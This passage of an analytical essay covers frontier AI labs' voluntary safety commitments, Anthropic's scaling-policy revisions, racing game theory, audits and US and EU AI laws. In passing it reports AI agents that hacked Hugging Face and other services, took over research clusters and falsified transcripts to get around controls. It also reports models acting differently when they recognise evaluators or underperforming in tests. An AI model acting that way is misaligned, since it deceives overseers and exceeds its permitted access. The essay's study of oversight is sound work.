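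Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic called it a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the protections weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, reports that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

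Anthropic hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time, because a launch would depend on them. It also expected other companies to copy the policy, and planned to use each threshold to persuade governments to act. It left the highest levels mostly undefined. Some of the protections it had in mind were probably more than any single company could provide, and it hoped governments would be ready to help by the time they were needed.

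An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough from the danger thresholds. If a model had passed one, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 protections in place and test again to confirm that the model didn't need stronger ones before deploying it.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated these protections, including the classifiers that screen requests and answers about weapons. It couldn't prove that its models had crossed the threshold, but it acted as a precaution. So the commitment did lead Anthropic to restrict what users could do based on what it had measured. Anthropic also says the policy led it to develop better classifiers. The protections turned out to be affordable, and they let Anthropic keep selling the model.

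### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the promise. It gave three reasons:

- Its biology tests had given ambiguous results, which made a weak case for asking others to slow down.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- One company probably couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible".

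Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It argued instead that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

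Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause. An episode that month shows how this could happen. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

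If Opus 4.6 had crossed the limit, Anthropic would have had to publish a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on sabotage risks, so the change made little practical difference to that model. But an outsider can't easily tell a sensible revision from one made because a model was about to reach the limit.

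The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In the 2023 version, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Some people felt misled when version 3.0 appeared, because Anthropic had let them believe the promise was firm.

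Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but changed their minds. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, and actually pausing would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. People will be less alarmed if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high but still defends the release. However, Williams and Freund had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would have used the footnote to escape.

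That seems right about honesty, but admitting that it may not stop restrains a company no more than a false promise to stop would. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that any frontier developer whose model crosses a threshold harmlessly will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. He would still like them to honour a threshold when they think the case shouldn't count.

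### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, was the newest version the company listed on 2 December 2026. Under this policy, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so if safety required it.

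It promises to delay development only in cases that depend on its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written competitors into their frameworks too, though in different ways:

| Developer | Condition | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
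| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly lower its own requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly, while staying more protective than the other developer |
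| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do or don't adopt similar protections | Possibly make its own adoption of some protections depend on theirs |

OpenAI's clause starts from strong protections and allows the company to reduce them. Anthropic's old footnote did the same, but its new policy starts from weaker protections and adds stronger ones if its rivals do or if it is well ahead. If every company is careful, the two approaches lead to much the same protections. If one company is careless, OpenAI's clause at least requires a public admission before the others relax theirs.

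Anthropic's first condition is a promise to do what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. It will be hard to invoke, because a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals are building in private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. The condition also doesn't apply in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

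Anthropic's argument assumes that a developer gains nothing by slowing down alone. Whether that's true depends on what the others would do and how much each side minds losing. We can work this out for Carlsmith's example, in which two countries decide whether to rush to build superintelligent AI. The example uses made-up figures for the risk of human extinction.

To find the best move, we also have to put a value on the outcomes other than extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0 points and a world your country leads is worth 100. If neither side rushes, the result is a shared world, valued halfway between one you lead and one your rival leads. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average value to your country under two attitudes to a rival-led world.

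| What happens | Risk of extinction | Value if a rival-led world is worth 50 | Value if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country rushes | 10% | 67.5 | 45 |
| Only your country rushes | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Only the rival rushes | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| Both rush | 55% | 35 | 25 |

If a rival-led world is worth 50 points to you, your best move is to do what the rival does. Rushing gets you 35 points instead of 20 if the rival rushes, and holding back gets you 67.5 instead of 50 if the rival holds back. If the rival values the outcomes the same way, this is a stag hunt, and restraint is stable as long as each side expects it of the other.

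If a country thinks a rival-led world is as bad as extinction, it does better by rushing whether its rival rushes (25 points to 0) or holds back (50 to 45). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would prefer 45 points each to 25 each, but neither can bring that about alone. With Carlsmith's risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if a country values a rival-led world at less than about 11 points, so it would have to dislike its rival's victory very much before restraint stopped making sense.

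The result is more sensitive to how much a slowdown reduces the risk. In the 50-point case, if holding back reduced the risk only to 40%, the shared world would be worth 0.6 × 75, or 45 points, and rushing alone would again be better. Mutual restraint is stable only if the risk falls below about 33%. The case for slowing down therefore depends partly on technical safety work, because each side has little reason to stick to a pause that nobody uses to make AI safer.

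With the values in the 50-point column, your country does better by holding back only if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. More rivals make that threshold harder to reach. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

Carlsmith also describes a case where restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose that when both countries rush, each system can cause extinction independently. Humanity then survives only if both systems are safe, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the surviving world is shared, rushing alongside the rival is worth 15 points to you, less than the 20 you would get by letting the rival rush alone.

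The hopeful versions of the game no longer work if one country puts the risk of rushing at only 5%. It then expects 95 points from rushing alone, more than it could get from a perfectly safe shared world, so it may not want an agreement. Each side may also believe that its own AI would be safer, as was assumed for the 50% and 60% figures, but the two sides can't both be right.

Companies differ somewhat from countries because they can lose customers and staff within months, and a company that stops can't prevent the others from continuing. But their expectations of each other matter for the same reason. Carlsmith warns that predictions of a race can be self-fulfilling, because a developer that assumes everyone else will rush has a reason to rush too.

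In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also reward caution. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and those companies then tend to become interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices such as publishing a risk report, which require little sacrifice and attract talent. It's harder to see how it would get a company to give up a year of progress. Amodei also accepts that Anthropic's influence is greatest when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

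### OpenAI stops some of its training

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI held back much of its own work, though no law required it to. It first stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the remaining workloads one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave no start date for that run and wanted stronger evidence from smaller runs that its models would behave well. A significant number of workloads involving Astra also remained stopped until they met stricter security rules.

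OpenAI says these steps caused great cost and delay. The expanded monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. This is evidence against the view that a frontier developer will never slow down while its rivals continue.

The pause was narrow, though. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout. Customers were using Astra by September, so any delay to that model lasted only weeks. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had taken over parts of its research systems and embarrassed it in public, and Fortune adds that they had hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

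Stopping after an accident shows that a company can stop, but if-then commitments were supposed to make companies stop earlier, in response to a test. One of OpenAI's two stated triggers fit that purpose, which was early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The other was the break-in. OpenAI concluded that it needed safeguards beyond its existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would revise the framework.

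### A letter from 1,171 employees

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work. The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories.

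They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

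The letter is some evidence that the race is a stag hunt. If senior people at several rivals say publicly that they'd want the option of slowing down together, each company has more reason to expect restraint from the others. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

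But the signatories gave up very little by signing. They asked for the means to slow down and didn't ask any company to do so yet. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is probably accurate, and also a convenient explanation for a company that carries on.

### How companies keep smaller promises

Frontier developers have made many smaller promises, and outsiders can check some of them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security, research and other matters. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how far each company's public conduct matched its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%.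 The scores depend on what companies disclose, so some may have done more than they said. Even so, the scores show that companies often make public promises without demonstrating that they have kept them.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as choosing the best of several attempts. It had also promised a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold, but it hadn't designed the tests in one subject to provide that buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had caused much risk. It then changed the policy to allow six months between tests instead of three and to drop the fixed buffer.

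These are minor failures, and Anthropic reported them itself. Its response is more telling, because it brought its commitments and its practice closer together partly by loosening the commitments. Its reasons were respectable, since rushing tests makes them worse, but a regulated company would have had to persuade someone outside the company before making that change.

A company can also break a promise without noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months, which led it to revise an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risk for the worse. Good intentions wouldn't have helped, but an outside inspector might have found the gap sooner.

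Anthropic has done well on some of its non-binding goals. It planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its reward programmes for outside hackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. So a company can keep a commitment even without a penalty for breaking it. But this goal suited Anthropic's business, because better jailbreak testing makes it easier to release models.

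### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

The most demanding test of a self-imposed limit came in autumn 2026, over AI that speeds up AI research. Faster progress would bring all the other dangers forward, leaving less time to prepare for each. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold would be reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automated research.

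Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If developers triple the computing power they use in a normal year and also triple what they get out of each unit, the combined gain is 9 times. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) in a single year. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because researchers still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

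Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July 2026. The new wording excludes the case where AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors offset the speedup, so the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend wouldn't lead to runaway acceleration. That's a fair point, but the company's next Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the change.

In the public version of that report, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain below a factor of 2. It was less sure in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

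METR had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and said the public version had understated the speed-up. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

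The measurements are far too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice. METR's broader study concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The more serious criticism is that Anthropic told the public it was below the line while privately thinking it might not be. Readers also can't check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

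Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its position changed over three versions of the prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares them:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
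| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The day before the last of these, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. There's also a good reason to count expectations, because benchmark results show the effects of research already done, and a company that waits for them will act late. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

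Under Anthropic's current policy, reaching the threshold commits it to several kinds of work but not to pausing. It must pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and test its models' alignment systematically. It must also publish Risk Reports on the results, with outside review. Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer at this point should be able to argue strongly that neither its own chief executive nor hackers backed by leading states could easily use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if other developers don't.

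Under the old policy, a developer that reached a comparable threshold without adequate protections was supposed to stop. That limit no longer applied by the time of this measurement. In Anthropic's defence, METR judged the risk from the July models to be low, and Anthropic had let outsiders examine far more than any law required. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. In early December, the policy page listed no new version.

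Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had described concern among researchers inside AI companies after the Hugging Face break-in. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

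Employees can check a developer in a way that a policy document can't, because the developer needs them to train models. They may persuade managers, refuse work or speak to the press. But they have jobs and often shares to lose, and those who resign are replaced by people who worry less.

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he now thinks AI companies have to slow down, and he proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

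## Do audits and laws make the limits binding?

Anthropic set the threshold that it reached in November 2026, measured its own progress against it and decided what should follow. An external check gives at least one of those jobs to someone other than the developer. At the end of 2026, few such checks could stop a frontier model. The European Union can order a model off its market, but American state laws mostly require developers to publish what they do and report accidents, and the outside audits that six American companies have promised are voluntary.

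### What a better tool can't supply

A more accurate test would have helped Anthropic estimate how much AI was speeding up its research, but the company would still have decided what to publish. METR had read Anthropic's private report and had no product to launch, so it could point out that the public version understated the speed-up.

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause was that less careful rivals would carry on. A law that puts the same duty on every developer removes much of that argument. In the prisoner's dilemma version of Carlsmith's example, rushing alone was worth 50 points to a country and mutual restraint only 45. A fine for rushing worth more than 5 points would make restraint the better choice if the rival also holds back, and a fine above 25 points would make it better even if the rival rushes. A government can impose such a fine on two companies in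 its territory, although no authority can impose one on two great powers.

Outside researchers also need the right to examine models. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, leading developers' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, so anyone who tried to get past a model's safeguards risked a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for this work. Companies do give chosen testers access, but they can keep it brief or decide not to offer it again.

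A company that breaks a voluntary promise mostly risks embarrassment. A legal penalty can be a stronger deterrent if it's large enough. Suppose a company would earn $200 million by breaching a limit to launch a month early, and the regulator catches half of all breaches. The fine would have to exceed $400 million for the breach to lose money on average.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it demands | Can it stop a model? |
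|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure and incident reports | No, unless the developer's own published framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Enforceable since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, with some outside evaluation | Yes, on the European market |
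| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside audit | No |
| Three federal proposals | Not yet law | Testing, by outside organisations or the government | Yes, if Congress passes one |
| Industry standards body | Under discussion | Undecided | Undecided |

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

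SB 53 makes each company's own safety standard enforceable but does not set one itself. A developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore allow a company to drop a promise to pause, much as Anthropic did in February, if it explained the change publicly.

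SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The report also warned that transparency alone isn't enough, citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire outside auditors. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without robust outside verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly blatant cases.

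Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defend SB 53 as a first step. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. They also want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

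SB 53's rules on incidents look too narrow. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' falsified transcripts qualify.

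New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

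The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which also asks for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

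Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can examine models itself, demand changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

Withdrawal does limit release, but only in Europe, and the developer can keep using the model elsewhere. It's also unclear how far the Act applies to models that never go on sale. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

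### Promises and bills in Washington

The United States has no federal law that sets safety duties for frontier models. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord promising internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. The phrase "morally binding" came from President Trump, who opposes legislation.

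On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first dates for the accord's commitments. Each company will hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have them meet by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

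Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. In July 2026 a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

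Much of the argument was about state law. Stan (2026) describes a Senate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden the states' AI laws. Two days later, in a letter published by ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government and mandatory audits by independent organisations. They opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

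The proposals under consideration in December are much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the new MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. Both rely on independent organisations to do the testing. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

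Of the three, only SAFE addresses the speed of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

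FINRA is a private organisation, but a government agency supervises it, and brokers who deal with the public have to join. A broker that FINRA expels therefore can't keep dealing with the public. If an AI standards body had no such legal backing, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave, and the body's rules would be another voluntary commitment. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that design choices like these will decide whether a body modelled on FINRA works.

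The US government's most forceful intervention against a frontier model so far has come through export controls, which made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to all its users for almost three weeks in June 2026.

### What companies do with outsiders' findings

Outside evaluators have published findings about frontier models since at least 2023. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their work as critical. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines whether companies act on what the evaluators find.

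Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 described a possible safety hazard, as judged by the companies' own safety frameworks, in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. The team looked for a specific public response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

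For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found none that was specific and proportionate. They also traced 40 of the 211 hazards into some kind of policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies addressed without saying so, because a response counted only if the company documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. Companies have some reason not to disclose fixes, since describing one can reveal the original weakness. But outsiders can't tell from a company's silence whether the problem still exists.

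The study suggests borrowing formal procedures for response and follow-up from industries such as drugs, energy and transport. Requiring a response can help even if the investigator can't give orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't compel anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days of receiving one. A similar rule for AI wouldn't force developers to fix anything, but a developer that decided not to would have to say so publicly.

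### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is one of the most thorough by outsiders at a frontier developer. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days at its offices. After they noted gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. It also gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Wijk and colleagues thought the fuller data greatly strengthened their work, and they praise OpenAI for bringing them in before its own investigation had finished.

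OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs during training in May and the agents' takeover of a research cluster on 19 July. It excluded its own investigation and its planned repairs too. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

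METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

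*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. A six-day review whose scope the company chose is much closer to the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues also explain that publishing more documents can't replace an audit, because many relevant details are confidential for good reasons and only experts can interpret them.

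### Can auditors do better than the developers?

To find out what a model can do, auditors have to use the same kinds of capability evaluation as developers, and these are weak at establishing upper limits. Auditors also usually have less time and computing power. If a model performs below its ability in the developer's tests, it may well do the same in an auditor's.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026 the research group Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously and to reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Older models sometimes showed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do,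 which makes the problem harder to detect.

However, auditors can check some things without a capability test. Staff and records can show whether a monitor was running, who saw an alert and what they did about it. Rein and Kaufman found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring largely by reading code and settings and interviewing staff. An inspector could have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers without knowing how much chemistry the model had learned. Outside audits could add most at present on questions like these, because the answers are definite and the company has reasons not to ask.

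Audits need deep access, which conflicts with the auditors' independence. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless as none. But he expects auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

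They also distrust Anthropic's plan to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Amodei says the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but if Anthropic decides what counts as proprietary, readers have to trust the company being audited. A regulator or court could decide disputed cases instead.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor known for reporting problems may lose business. Economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI auditors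 could be paid the same way, even though a model's intentions are much harder to measure than smoke.

Experts are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and frontier developers recruit from the same pool. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected their conclusions, but an independent auditing profession is hard to build when the companies being audited are also the most attractive employers.

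### The case against strong rules

Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit AI's power with ordinary engineering and management, but they are wary of laws that restrict which models people may build or release. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic measures on it. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, such measures could do serious damage.

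They worry mainly that strict rules could leave a few developers in control of the technology, because a licence is much easier to get for a company with a hundred lawyers. Society would then depend on a handful of models, and one flaw could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening likely targets of attack and making it easier to recover from harm. They do favour rules that reduce uncertainty about AI's risks, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 is fairly close to what they recommend.

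The concern about concentration is reasonable, but the original FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by giving smaller developers lighter duties. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a rule limited to the largest models excludes fewer competitors than a general licence would. The argument for resilience suits harms such as fraud, which banks can recover from. It is harder to apply to the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic, because hospitals can't repair the damage afterwards.

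### Who has to prove what

Uncertainty can also support the opposite conclusion, depending on who has to provide the proof. Under most current rules, a developer may release a model unless somebody shows it's too dangerous, whereas a drug company has to show its product is safe and effective before selling it. Drug trials are imperfect too and miss rare side effects, but the system still keeps many bad drugs off the market because a company with inconclusive results doesn't get approval.

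Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. Tests clearly reveal the danger in four of them, give ambiguous results for five, and wrongly make one look safe. Of the 90 safe models, 45 look safe and 45 get ambiguous results.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| The government must show that a model is dangerous | 6 | 0 |
| The developer must show that a model is safe | 1 | 45 |

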